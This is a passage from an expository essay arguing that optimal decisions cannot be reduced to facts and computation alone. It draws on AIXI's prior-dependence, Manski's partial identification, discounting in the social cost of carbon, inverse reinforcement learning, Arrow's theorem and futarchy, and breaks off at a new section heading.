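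No computer can run AIXI, but if one could, AIXI would earn the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable worlds with these weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how this average is also used to measure intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to many other utility functions, provided that they assign nearly the same utility to histories that agree for long enough, but somebody still has to choose the function.

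*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* says that AIXI is essentially uniquely defined, whereas Bayesian statistics leaves the choice of prior open. If so, AIXI would remove the personal probabilities that Savage's theory takes as inputs. The word "essentially" is needed because someone must still choose the programming language (strictly, the universal machine), which affects the length of each program.

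For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters little in the long run. If someone only watches a sequence that a program generates, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Changing the machine changes that length by at most a constant, but that constant may exceed the number of observations anyone will ever make.

### Priors that no data correct

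An agent's actions affect which data it sees. If the longer of the two programs had 14 bits instead of 13, its probability would be 1/17, and pulling the lever would be worth only about 0.59 per step. AIXI would then leave the lever alone. Both programs predict the same rewards unless the lever is pulled, so AIXI would never find out which was right. A one-bit difference in a program's length between two machines can therefore change what AIXI does for the rest of its life.

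*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any policy a computer can follow, there is a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI stick to it. The prior assigns a high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward if it deviates even once. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and this world has a probability of about 99 per cent. Deviating is then worth less than 0.01, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Nothing it sees while following the policy can lower the 99 per cent, because this world looks the same as the normal one until the agent deviates.

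The policy can be very bad. In one example it predicts only a third of a series of bits correctly, and an AIXI with the corresponding prior does no better, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. If the agent has a limited lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which the agent's actions make no difference to what it expects, so every policy is optimal.

These priors undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI scores highest only when the measure of intelligence uses the same machine as the agent. With a different machine, AIXI can score almost as low as possible, and an agent that does nothing can score almost as high as possible. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable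 worlds are included. This is because whenever two policies choose different actions, there is a world where the first is rewarded forever and the second gets nothing.

One could object that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require that the machine and some ordinary machine can each run the other's programs with few extra bits, but then someone has to choose the ordinary machine. The requirement may not exclude much either. In the 99 per cent example, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends largely on how complicated the dogma is, so a machine with a simple dogma could meet the requirement.

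Sensible people can reject dogmatic priors, as they would ignore a doctor who was certain that every new drug was poison. But doing so means judging which worlds are plausible, and that judgement is an opinion of fact. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as optimal with respect to its prior, so its optimality depends on the choice of prior. *Against strong bayesianism* warns that appeals to optimality proofs often create an "illusion of objectivity", and the warning seems justified here.

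### What an agent can be sure of learning

A weaker hope is that a good agent would eventually learn to act well, whatever its prior. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this. A strongly optimal agent's expected rewards approach the best available in every computable world. A weakly optimal agent only has to meet this standard on average over time, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

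They proved that no agent can be strongly optimal under any discounting that a computer can calculate. In one world, "up" always gives a reward of one half and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row there. But in a second world, a long enough run of "down" after that point leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent never makes that run, so it sees the same rewards in both worlds and never discovers the higher reward.

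Weakly optimal agents do exist for a constant discount factor, though no computer can run them. None exist for some kinds of discounting under which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Whether an agent can learn the facts therefore depends partly on how patient it is, which is partly a matter of value. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not, because it eventually stops exploring.

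Researchers have since designed agents that explore more. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) studied Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. He proved that the value of this policy converges to that of the best policy. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its average loss per step also shrinks towards zero.

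The workshop could recover from a wasted repair, but in some problems the agent gets only one chance. Hutter gives an example in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to nothing forever, and the agent can't know beforehand which is which. No policy does well in both versions of this world. He argues that an agent can't be blamed for failing where every agent would fail. That is a fair defence of AIXI, but it doesn't support the reduction claim, because the agent has to make the decision that matters before it has any data, with only its prior to guide it.

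The definitions of optimality also fail to penalise such disasters, because they compare an agent with the best it could do from its present position. As Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge, an agent that has entered an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, cite a result that agents meeting the stronger standards of exploration are certain to die. They prefer to judge an agent by its own prior, as AIXI's designers do, and say that researchers widely regard this as the best standard available despite its problems.

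If some policy can learn to act optimally in every world of a given class, then an agent that plans in AIXI's way over that class will learn to do so too. This is the case for Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get back to any state, provided that the agent becomes more and more patient. The effect of the prior then eventually fades. But the class of all computable worlds contains traps, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

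### When the world contains other agents

Every result so far that guarantees good predictions assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. This assumption is hard to satisfy when the world includes other agents who reason in the same way. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If you try to predict your opponent by simulating her reasoning, and she does the same to you, each simulation has to include the other, so neither finishes.

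Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, after work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. Each player needs a set of hypotheses about the others that includes the strategies they will use. If the others are also choosing their best responses, the set has to contain the best responses to its own hypotheses. AIXI's set does not, because it contains only worlds that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate a second AIXI.

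*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program also consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite of the answer. To avoid a contradiction, the oracle answers such a query at random, with equal chances. The program's output is then equally random, which is consistent with the oracle's answer.

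With such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable prior over the set. Players who use Thompson sampling then learn to play almost as well as possible against one another, even if they don't know the rules of the game at first. This solves a problem on which earlier work had mostly produced impossibility proofs.

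But the solution depends on all the players consulting the same oracle. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can each expect the other to keep left, or each expect the other to keep right, and both pairs of expectations are consistent. A shared oracle coordinates the drivers by selecting one pair. Nothing in the proof explains how real drivers would come to share an oracle, and if they followed different ones they could collide.

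Meulemans and colleagues use the same device for agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays an exact copy of itself in a game where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. It reasons that its copy will choose as it does, so it cooperates. The researchers argue that a preference for simple hypotheses supports this reasoning, because a world of similar agents has a shorter description. But the repair takes one side in the dispute over Newcomb's boxes, which was about whether to reason this way.

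### The patients nobody treated

Ordinary statistics has a similar problem. Suppose doctors treated half of a large population, and 60 per cent of the treated patients recovered. How many would have recovered if the doctors had treated everyone?

The treated half contributes 0.5 × 60 = 30 percentage points. The other half contributes 0.5 times the percentage who would have recovered with treatment. Nobody observed that percentage, because those patients weren't treated, and it could be anything from 0 to 100. The answer therefore lies between 30 and 80 per cent. Recording a million more patients in the same way would not narrow this range.

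Economists call this an identification problem. Identification asks whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the quantity sought. The economist Charles Manski has worked on ranges of this sort since 1990. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, summarises the logic of research as assumptions plus data giving conclusions. Suppose that 40 per cent of the untreated patients recovered anyway. The same data then support very different conclusions, depending on what one assumes:

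| Assumption | Recovery if everyone is treated |
|---|---|
| None | 30–80% |
| With treatment, the untreated half would have done no better than the treated half | 30–60% |
| The treatment never prevents a recovery | 50–80% |
| Both of the above | 50–60% |
| With treatment, the untreated half would have done exactly as well as the treated half | 60% |

The second row might be reasonable if doctors chose the patients most likely to recover, and the third if the treatment is known to be harmless. The data are consistent with every row, so we can't use them to choose between the assumptions. Manski describes the trade-off as a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable.

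Better data can replace an assumption. If a lottery had decided who received the treatment, the two halves would have differed only by chance, and a large enough sample would have given the answer of 60 per cent. But if a tenth of the people chosen for treatment had dropped out, and 60 per cent of the rest had recovered, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 54 to 64 per cent. Applying the result to another country or a later year also requires assuming that those patients would respond in the same way. For the workshop, the equivalent experiment was to try a repair.

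A prior can turn the range into a single number, but here that number will always depend on the prior. Suppose one doctor believes that 20 per cent of the untreated patients would have recovered with treatment and another believes 80 per cent would have. The first then puts the overall figure at 40 per cent and the second at 70, and more of the same data will never narrow the gap.

AIXI would give more weight to the simpler explanation. Manski asks whether preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data leads to better policy, and knows of no work in philosophy that answers this. His objection applies less to AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data, than to a scientist who picks one and discards the rest. But AIXI's weights still favour short programs, and a short program may not predict well how untreated patients would respond.

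People can still make sensible decisions when they know only a range for a probability. Suppose an older treatment is known to cure half of all patients, and a new one would cure between 30 and 80 per cent. Someone who guards against the worst result will keep the older treatment. Someone who wants to limit the possible loss from a wrong choice will prefer the new one, because adopting it could lower the cure rate by at most 20 percentage points, while rejecting it could mean missing a gain of 30. Giving the new treatment to only 60 per cent of patients would limit that loss to 12 points, and choosing those patients by lottery would also reveal its true cure rate. All three choices use the same facts and need almost no computation.

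Governments often want a single number instead. Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed American laws. In March 2010 it predicted that two health care bills would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. For the following decade it gave only a broad range, saying the uncertainties were too great for detailed projections. As Manski points out, the uncertainty can't have begun suddenly after ten years. The single figure depended on assumptions about how patients, doctors and employers would react, and anyone who took it as a fact was accepting those assumptions without seeing them.

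### Can scientists report only the facts?

Different priors and assumptions can lead to different opinions of fact. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values also affect which hypotheses scientists accept. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

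Expected utility gives the same result. If releasing a dangerous batch of a drug is 99 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, a company should release a batch only if the probability that it is safe is above 99 per cent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, as they might be for buckles, anything above 50 per cent would be enough. The required probability depends only on how bad one mistake is compared with the other.

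The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that one hypothesis may matter to many decisions. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single verdict on its safety would suit both uses. A report that the batch has a 98 per cent chance of being safe would suit both. The reduction claim depends on this division of labour, in which the scientist supplies the facts and whoever makes the decision judges how bad each outcome would be.

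Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 98 per cent, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 98 per cent, so the question of how much evidence is enough comes up again. Jeffrey's defenders can stop this regress by answering that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. That seems right, since a doctor can be fairly sure of rain without first concluding that she is fairly sure.

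A later rejoinder, made by the philosopher Heather Douglas in 2000, is harder to answer. She argued that scientists make such choices long before they report a result. In her main example, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. The data therefore already contain the pathologists' judgements before anyone calculates a probability.

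With unlimited computation, Jeffrey's side has a better answer than real scientists have. Pathologists sort slides into two groups partly because nobody could keep track of every doubtful reading. A computer without limits could store the images, give each slide a probability of showing a tumour, and carry that uncertainty through to the final report, so nobody would have to sort the slides until someone had to act.

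The computer would still need a prior to get from an image to a probability. Where the data allow a range of probabilities, its report would depend on that prior however many slides it used. The scientist could instead report the whole range, which would keep her own values out of the report, but a regulator given a range of 30 to 80 per cent would still have to decide how cautious to be.

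## Can the values be read from data, or must someone choose them?

A regulator who knew every fact would still have to say what each outcome is worth. In the workshop example, everyone knows what the machine earns, how often it wears out and what a repair costs, but the best decision still depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the workshop should repair a worn machine. At 0.8, it should keep running the machine, because a worn machine is worth 20 if run and 19 if repaired. The best decision changes at a discount factor of 6/7, or about 0.86.

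The owner can take the discount factor from the market instead of from her own patience. Suppose she can borrow and lend as much as she likes at 10 per cent per period. A pound next period is then worth 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91p, now, however patient she is. Since 0.91 is above 6/7, she should repair the machine, and if she is impatient she can borrow against the extra earnings and spend the money today. The economist Irving Fisher set out this argument in *The Theory of Interest* (1930), and it works well for a firm with good credit. But it requires that the loan is available and that the person who pays for the repair also receives the later earnings.

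### The price of a tonne of carbon

In climate policy, people alive now would pay to cut emissions, and much of the benefit would go to people born after they have died. Economists summarise that benefit as the social cost of carbon, the money value of all the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does over the centuries. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) estimates it using three discount rates. A discount rate is another way of writing a discount factor. A rate of 2 per cent a year means multiplying by 1 ÷ 1.02, or about 0.98, for each year of delay. The middle two columns of the table give the report's estimates in 2020 dollars. The last column shows how each rate changes the value of a single sum if the rate stays the same for a century.

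| Discount rate | Tonne emitted in 2020 | Tonne emitted in 2030 | Present value of $1,000 of harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 | $140 | $85 |
| 2.0% | $190 | $230 | $138 |
| 1.5% | $340 | $380 | $226 |

EPA's own discount rates fall over time because future interest rates are uncertain. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5 per cent, $1,000 of harm a century away has an average present value of $155, the same as at a single rate of 1.88 per cent. For harm 300 years away, the equivalent single rate falls to 1.72 per cent, because nearly all of the average comes from the lower rate.

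Moving from EPA's highest discount rate to its lowest nearly triples the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. Switching between EPA's three models of climate damage, at the same rate, changes the estimate by less than a fifth.

The best-known dispute about the rate followed the *Stern Review* (2006), which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Both Stern and his main critic, William Nordhaus, used a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

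discount rate = δ + η × g.

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The remaining term, δ, is the yearly rate at which we discount people's welfare just because they live later.

Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, to allow only for the chance that humanity dies out, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3 per cent, his discount rate was 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent for δ, 2 for η and growth of about 2 per cent, for a rate of 5.5 per cent. At Stern's rate, $1,000 of harm a century from now counts as about $249 today, and at Nordhaus's rate as about $5. Stern wanted large cuts in emissions at once, while Nordhaus wanted modest cuts that would grow over time. When Nordhaus used Stern's discounting assumptions in his own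 model, the best carbon price rose about tenfold.

Nordhaus argued that δ and η should together match the return people actually earn on capital. At 5.5 per cent, $5 grows to over $1,000 in a century, so spending $100 now to prevent $1,000 of harm at the end of it looks like a poor way to help the people alive then. The argument holds if somebody invests the money and passes the proceeds on to them. EPA points out that nothing guarantees this, and that no market exists for safe assets that last as long as the harm. It also cites Ramsey, who thought it "ethically indefensible" to give later generations less weight merely because they come later.

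The market return also does not determine δ and η on its own. A return of 5.5 per cent with growth of 2 per cent fits Nordhaus's values, but it fits Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent equally well if η is 2.7. The two pairs give the same rate only while growth stays at 2 per cent. If growth stopped, Nordhaus's pair would give a rate of 1.5 per cent and the pair with Stern's δ would give 0.1 per cent. EPA still relied mainly on market interest rates, while acknowledging their limits.

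### Sorting the disagreements

In a dispute like this, it helps to know which parts are about facts. Robert and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis*, divide factual disagreements into scope, model and estimate, and disagreements about values into standing, criteria and weights. Applied to carbon, their categories look like this:

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
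| Scope (fact) | What does the analysis cover? | Whether to include harm from more acidic oceans, which EPA's figures omit |
| Model (fact) | How does the world work? | Whether heat lowers output for a year or slows growth for good |
| Estimate (fact) | What are the numbers? | How much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet |
| Standing (value) | Who counts? | Whether to count harm to people abroad |
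| Criteria (value) | What counts? | Whether losing a species matters apart from its use to people |
| Weights (value) | How much does each count? | How much less harm matters because it comes later |

Standing can matter even more than the discount rate. Counting harm to the whole world, instead of the United States alone, multiplies the cost of a tonne by about seven. The discount rate belongs in two rows, because δ and η are weights but growth is a forecast. Two people who give future generations the same weight may choose different rates if one expects faster growth.

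Research may settle a dispute about an estimate, but people who disagree about weights may have to bargain. Robert and Zeckhauser warn that advocates often do better by presenting a clash of values as a disagreement about data, because it is hard to talk people out of their values.

The American government has largely stopped pricing carbon. In May 2025 Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions because the uncertainties were too great (*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, 2025). The uncertainties he listed include how emissions affect the climate, how the world's population and economy will grow, and which discount rate to use. More research could narrow the first two, but no measurement of the climate would reveal the right δ. Clark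 also told agencies to consider only effects within the United States unless the law requires more, which is a decision about standing.

Where the law does require a money value, agencies must follow federal guidance from 2003, which uses discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, $1,000 of harm a century away is worth $1.15 now. A 2023 revision set a single rate of 2 per cent, but President Trump ordered its withdrawal. EDGI, a group that opposes the withdrawal, says in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that experts widely support 2 per cent. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by one of the revision's nine expert reviewers, says that most of them thought the new approach to discounting was ill-advised.

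In January 2026 EPA also stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, again because of uncertainty, according to Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. A spokesperson said the agency still considers those benefits. An official can weigh deaths against dollars without writing down a price, but then nobody else can check the weight used. A former EPA official told Hirji that the agency could publish a range instead, as it has before. For comparison, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that removing standards for cars and power plants would add about $780 billion in harm from air pollution.

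The EPA repealed the vehicle standards in February 2026. National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) reports that the agency mainly argued that it lacks the legal authority and that even ending all emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on the global climate by 2100. The size of that effect is an estimate, but whether a small change that affects billions of people is material depends partly on how much weight those effects are given.

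WVTF's *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (2026) reports that Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, puts that cost at $262 a tonne. Steve Haner of the Jefferson Forum calls the number made up and doubts that carbon dioxide is warming the planet by more than about one degree. Evidence can settle his objection about warming. If he accepted the usual forecasts and still rejected the $262, he would have to say whose losses should count for less.

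### Inferring values from behaviour

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that weights are facts too, because what people want is part of the world and affects what they buy, avoid and work for. Economists already estimate how much people value safety from the extra pay they accept for dangerous jobs. With enough observations of someone's choices, a computer might work out what she wants and then how to get it, without anyone having to offer an opinion.

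David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. A complete record of people's wants only describes the world. To get advice from it, we need a further premise, such as that people ought to get what they want. Hardly anyone would object to this premise when someone asks how to get what she wants. But a government that adopted it would have to decide whether to count people's wishes for their neighbours to do badly, and what to do about people born in 2200, who have made no choices yet.

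Even if we accept the premise, we still have to find out what people want. Suppose an observer knows all the facts about the machine and sees that the workshop never repairs it when a repair costs 5. The owner may have a discount factor of 0.8. She may have a discount factor of 0.9 but dislike the disruption of a repair as much as losing another 1. She may believe that a sound machine has a 60 per cent chance of wearing out, when the true chance is 50 per cent. Or she may want the most money over the long run and have miscalculated. Never repairing the machine is the right choice for her in the first two cases, but in the other two she is making a mistake and needs help.

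More varied observations would narrow this down. If the observer changes the price, she may find that the workshop repairs the machine whenever a repair costs less than 4. This fits a discount factor of 0.8 with no dislike of disruption, but it also fits a discount factor of 0.9 with a dislike worth about 1.8. To tell these apart, she could watch the same owner with a machine that has only a one in ten chance of wearing out each period. The owner would then pay up to about 13 for a repair if the discount factor is 0.8, and up to about 23 if it is 0.9. Real records are seldom so varied. In his 1987 study of how a bus depot in Madison, Wisconsin, replaced its engines, Rust fixed the discount factor in advance because he could not estimate it precisely from the data.

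Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the general problem of finding rewards that make an observed policy optimal in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They found that there are always many. For example, if the reward is zero in every state, every policy is optimal because they all earn the same total. To pick one answer, they preferred rewards that were small and that made the observed policy better than its alternatives by a wide margin. These preferences are reasonable, but the observed behaviour gives no grounds for them.

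Ng and Russell assumed that the person chooses well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into actions, well or badly. The workshop's owner may want money and be good at getting it, she may want to lose money and always choose the worst way of doing so, or she may want nothing and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same action in every possible situation, so watching her for longer can't show which is right.

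Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify her values. The description of someone who wants to lose money and always fails is hardly longer than that of someone who wants to make money and succeeds, because it only reverses the goal and the way she pursues it. Another very short explanation is that whatever she does is exactly what she wants. A realistic account of her particular wants and weaknesses will probably be longer than any of these, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

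The strange explanations are easy to dismiss in everyday life. When someone trips, we conclude that he didn't want to fall, because we assume that other people's wants and mistakes are roughly like our own. That assumption is much less helpful for judging how patient someone is. Someone who borrows at 25 per cent a year treats £1 next year as worth at most 80p now, which is the discount factor of 0.8 that made repairs a bad idea. EPA notes that people who rely on credit cards or payday loans may be acting on their real preferences, or may be short-sighted, poorly informed about finance or under pressure from poverty. An adviser will help them borrow or try to stop them depending on which explanation the adviser believes.

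### Asking people what they want

We could instead ask the borrowers. If a borrower says she regrets a loan, that is evidence of a mistake, as long as she is sincere and her later judgement is better than her earlier one. But people's answers about value can be insensitive to the facts. In a 1992 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much households would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seem to have been expressing concern about birds in general. A computer that treated their answers as prices would value each bird about 90 times less in the largest group than in the smallest.

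Another remedy is to assume something about how people make mistakes, for instance that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones and otherwise happen at random. A computer can then estimate a person's wants from her behaviour, and researchers often do this. But this assumption excludes steady biases such as short-sightedness, so the computer would count the payday loans as a preference.

A more cautious computer could keep several candidate utility functions and choose the policy with the best average score. Suppose it is unsure whether people would, on reflection, accept EPA's highest discount rate or its lowest. A tonne emitted in 2020 costs $230 on average if the two rates get equal weight, and $175 if the higher rate gets three-quarters of the weight. New evidence can shift the weights when the candidates predict different behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations all predict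 the same behaviour, so somebody has to set their weights, just as the doctors had to supply a prior for untreated patients.

People also leave things out when they state a goal. In *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945), the economist George Stigler searched 77 foods for the cheapest diet that would give a moderately active man enough calories and eight other nutrients. His answer cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices and consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. It was almost optimal. In 1947, clerks with desk calculators spent 120 working days finding the exact minimum using George Dantzig's new method, and it was only 24 cents lower.

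Stigler did not suggest that anyone should eat this way. Dietitians' low-cost diets were much more expensive, and he attributed the difference to taste, variety and the prestige of some foods. Dantzig later had a computer plan a diet for himself. He wanted to feel full, and he measured fullness by the weight of the food minus its water. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he ruled out vinegar, the next one included 200 stock cubes a day. Both menus correctly solved the problem he had set, and he noticed what he had left out of it only when he saw menus he didn't want to eat.

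### An objective for a whole economy

Dantzig's method solves linear programming problems, where the objective and the limits are all weighted sums. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had invented a version in the 1930s and hoped to plan an economy with it. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) gives two separate reasons this would have failed, even with honest managers and good data.

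Computation is one obstacle to planning an economy by optimisation. The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983, and planners have to treat a coat in Smolensk and the same coat in Moscow as separate products. With a thousand locations, they would have to choose 12 billion quantities. With the best methods known, solving a problem with a thousand times as many variables can take 30 billion times as long. Shalizi estimated that a fast modern computer would need about a thousand years to compute one plan.

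Unlimited computation would remove that obstacle, but the planners would still need an objective that specifies how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy. A firm can compare the profit on each, but the planners of a whole economy set the prices that determine profit, so they can't use profit to decide what the prices should be. Kantorovich avoided this problem by fixing the proportions in advance, say three nappies to every towel, and producing as many such bundles as possible, but someone still had to choose the proportions.

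No citizen could form a real preference about billions of quantities, so people would have to vote on summaries and let officials fill in the details. Shalizi objects that filling in the details depends on values just as much as writing the summary does. He does not think markets avoid the problem, because they respond only to demand backed by money, and so give the whims of the rich more weight than the needs of the poor. But he credits them with providing feedback. People often discover that they were wrong about what they wanted only when they get it, so even a plan everyone had agreed on would need correcting.

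### Combining many people's preferences

Suppose people did know what they wanted. Three partners own the workshop and have to decide whether to run, repair or replace the machine. Ana's order of preference is run, repair, replace. Ben's is repair, replace, run, and Cleo's is replace, run, repair. Two partners prefer running to repairing, two prefer repairing to replacing, and two prefer replacing to running. Each option loses to another, so majority voting gives the partners no best choice.

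Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that other voting rules can't escape such trouble. Consider any rule that turns the rankings of two or more people (but not infinitely many) into a single group ranking of three or more options. The rule has to work whatever the individual rankings are, and the group ranking must be complete and have no circles. Arrow's theorem says that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

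- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

A points system can violate the second condition. In one such system, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. If three people rank the options run, repair, replace, and two rank them repair, replace, run, then repairing beats running by seven points to six. If the two people then decide that replacing is the worst option and change their order to repair, run, replace, running wins by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their preference between running and repairing.

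Arrow's rules use only the order of people's preferences. If Ana barely cares and Ben's livelihood is at stake, the rankings don't show it. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which Pitis used to combine discount factors, instead uses utilities, which also reflect the risks people would take to get what they prefer. If each person's preferences and the group's meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

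This makes the group's choice an ordinary optimisation problem, but the theorem does not supply the weights. If a repair raises Ana's utility by 1 and lowers Ben's by 1, equal weights give a tie. But the unit of utility is arbitrary, so multiplying all of Ana's utilities by 10 describes the same preferences, and the repair then comes out ahead by 9. Setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 would fix the units, but it would treat a person who will be mildly annoyed like one who will lose her home.

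Harsanyi thought that we can compare people's welfare by imagining ourselves in their position, and he regarded such comparisons as judgements of fact. This is plausible in easy cases, since a broken leg is usually worse for one person than a missed bus is for another. Psychology might one day make finer comparisons possible, but someone would still have to decide how much each person counts. The theorem is consistent with equal weights, but also with giving foreigners no weight and people born in 2200 very little. Equal weights are an attractive moral principle, but more data would not prove wrong the people who reject them.

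### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson's proposal, which he calls futarchy, leaves these choices to voters and takes only the probabilities from a market. Elected representatives would agree on a formula for national welfare and a way to measure it afterwards. For each proposed law, speculators would bet separately on how high welfare will be if the law passes and if it fails. Bets on the case that doesn't happen would be void. The law would pass if the betting prices clearly implied higher welfare with it than without it.

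This method can overrule a unanimous public. Suppose that under a new law, the north of a country gains 10 and the south loses 12 if a river floods, and the reverse happens if it doesn't. Northerners are 90 per cent sure that the river will flood, and southerners are 90 per cent sure that it won't, so each region expects to gain 7.8. But if the formula counts the regions equally, the total is a loss of 2 either way, and no honest market price could favour the law. Zeckhauser and Aanund Hylland proved in 1979 that almost any method of combining beliefs and values separately will sometimes conflict with what everyone wants. In this example, rejecting the law seems right, because the regions agree only by holding beliefs that can't both be true.

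A more serious objection is that traders bet on what will happen if a law passes, which may differ from what the law will cause. Suppose that hiring more police always cuts crime by a tenth, but a city hires them only when its officials expect a bad year. In a bad year there are 150 crimes without the extra police and 135 with them, and in a normal year there are 100 without them. Traders who know this will predict 135 crimes if the city hires and 100 if it doesn't, so hiring appears to increase crime. One remedy is to let a lottery decide a small share of cases and count only the bets on those. The lottery doesn't depend on what officials expect, so, as with the untreated patients, it supplies data that their choices could not.

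The formula is harder to repair. Voters disagree about what belongs in it, and Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of formulas as it does to rankings of laws. Anything the formula leaves out counts for nothing, so a law to feed the nation on flour and beans could score well under a measure of welfare that ignored taste. A commenter on *Decision Theory Remains Neglected* attributed most of their resistance to decision theory to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Representatives could revise the formula after each bad result, as Dantzig did with his menus, but a country would have fewer chances to do so.

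Hanson has a different explanation for the resistance. He suspects that executives want room to justify whatever suits them and their allies. He reports that firms he tried to interest in prediction markets accepted them for small decisions but preferred more flexible methods for big ones. At the missile company where he worked in 1984, a manager complained that the government customer refused to use decision theory to set the thickness of missile walls, though it allowed such methods for details. If Hanson is right, legislators would have the same reason to keep the welfare formula vague, or to rewrite it once they saw which laws the market favoured.

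## How much computation would the best policy need, and what if there is less?

Even if Hanson's legislators agreed on a welfare formula and speculators supplied all the probabilities, someone would still have to find the best policy. The third premise of the reduction claim is that unlimited computation would find it. Whether this is true depends on what "unlimited" means. It could mean an ordinary computer with as much speed, memory and time as anyone likes, but that computer would still run a program that has to finish before anyone can use the answer. It could also mean a machine that does things no program can do, however long the program runs.

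### The curse of dimensionality

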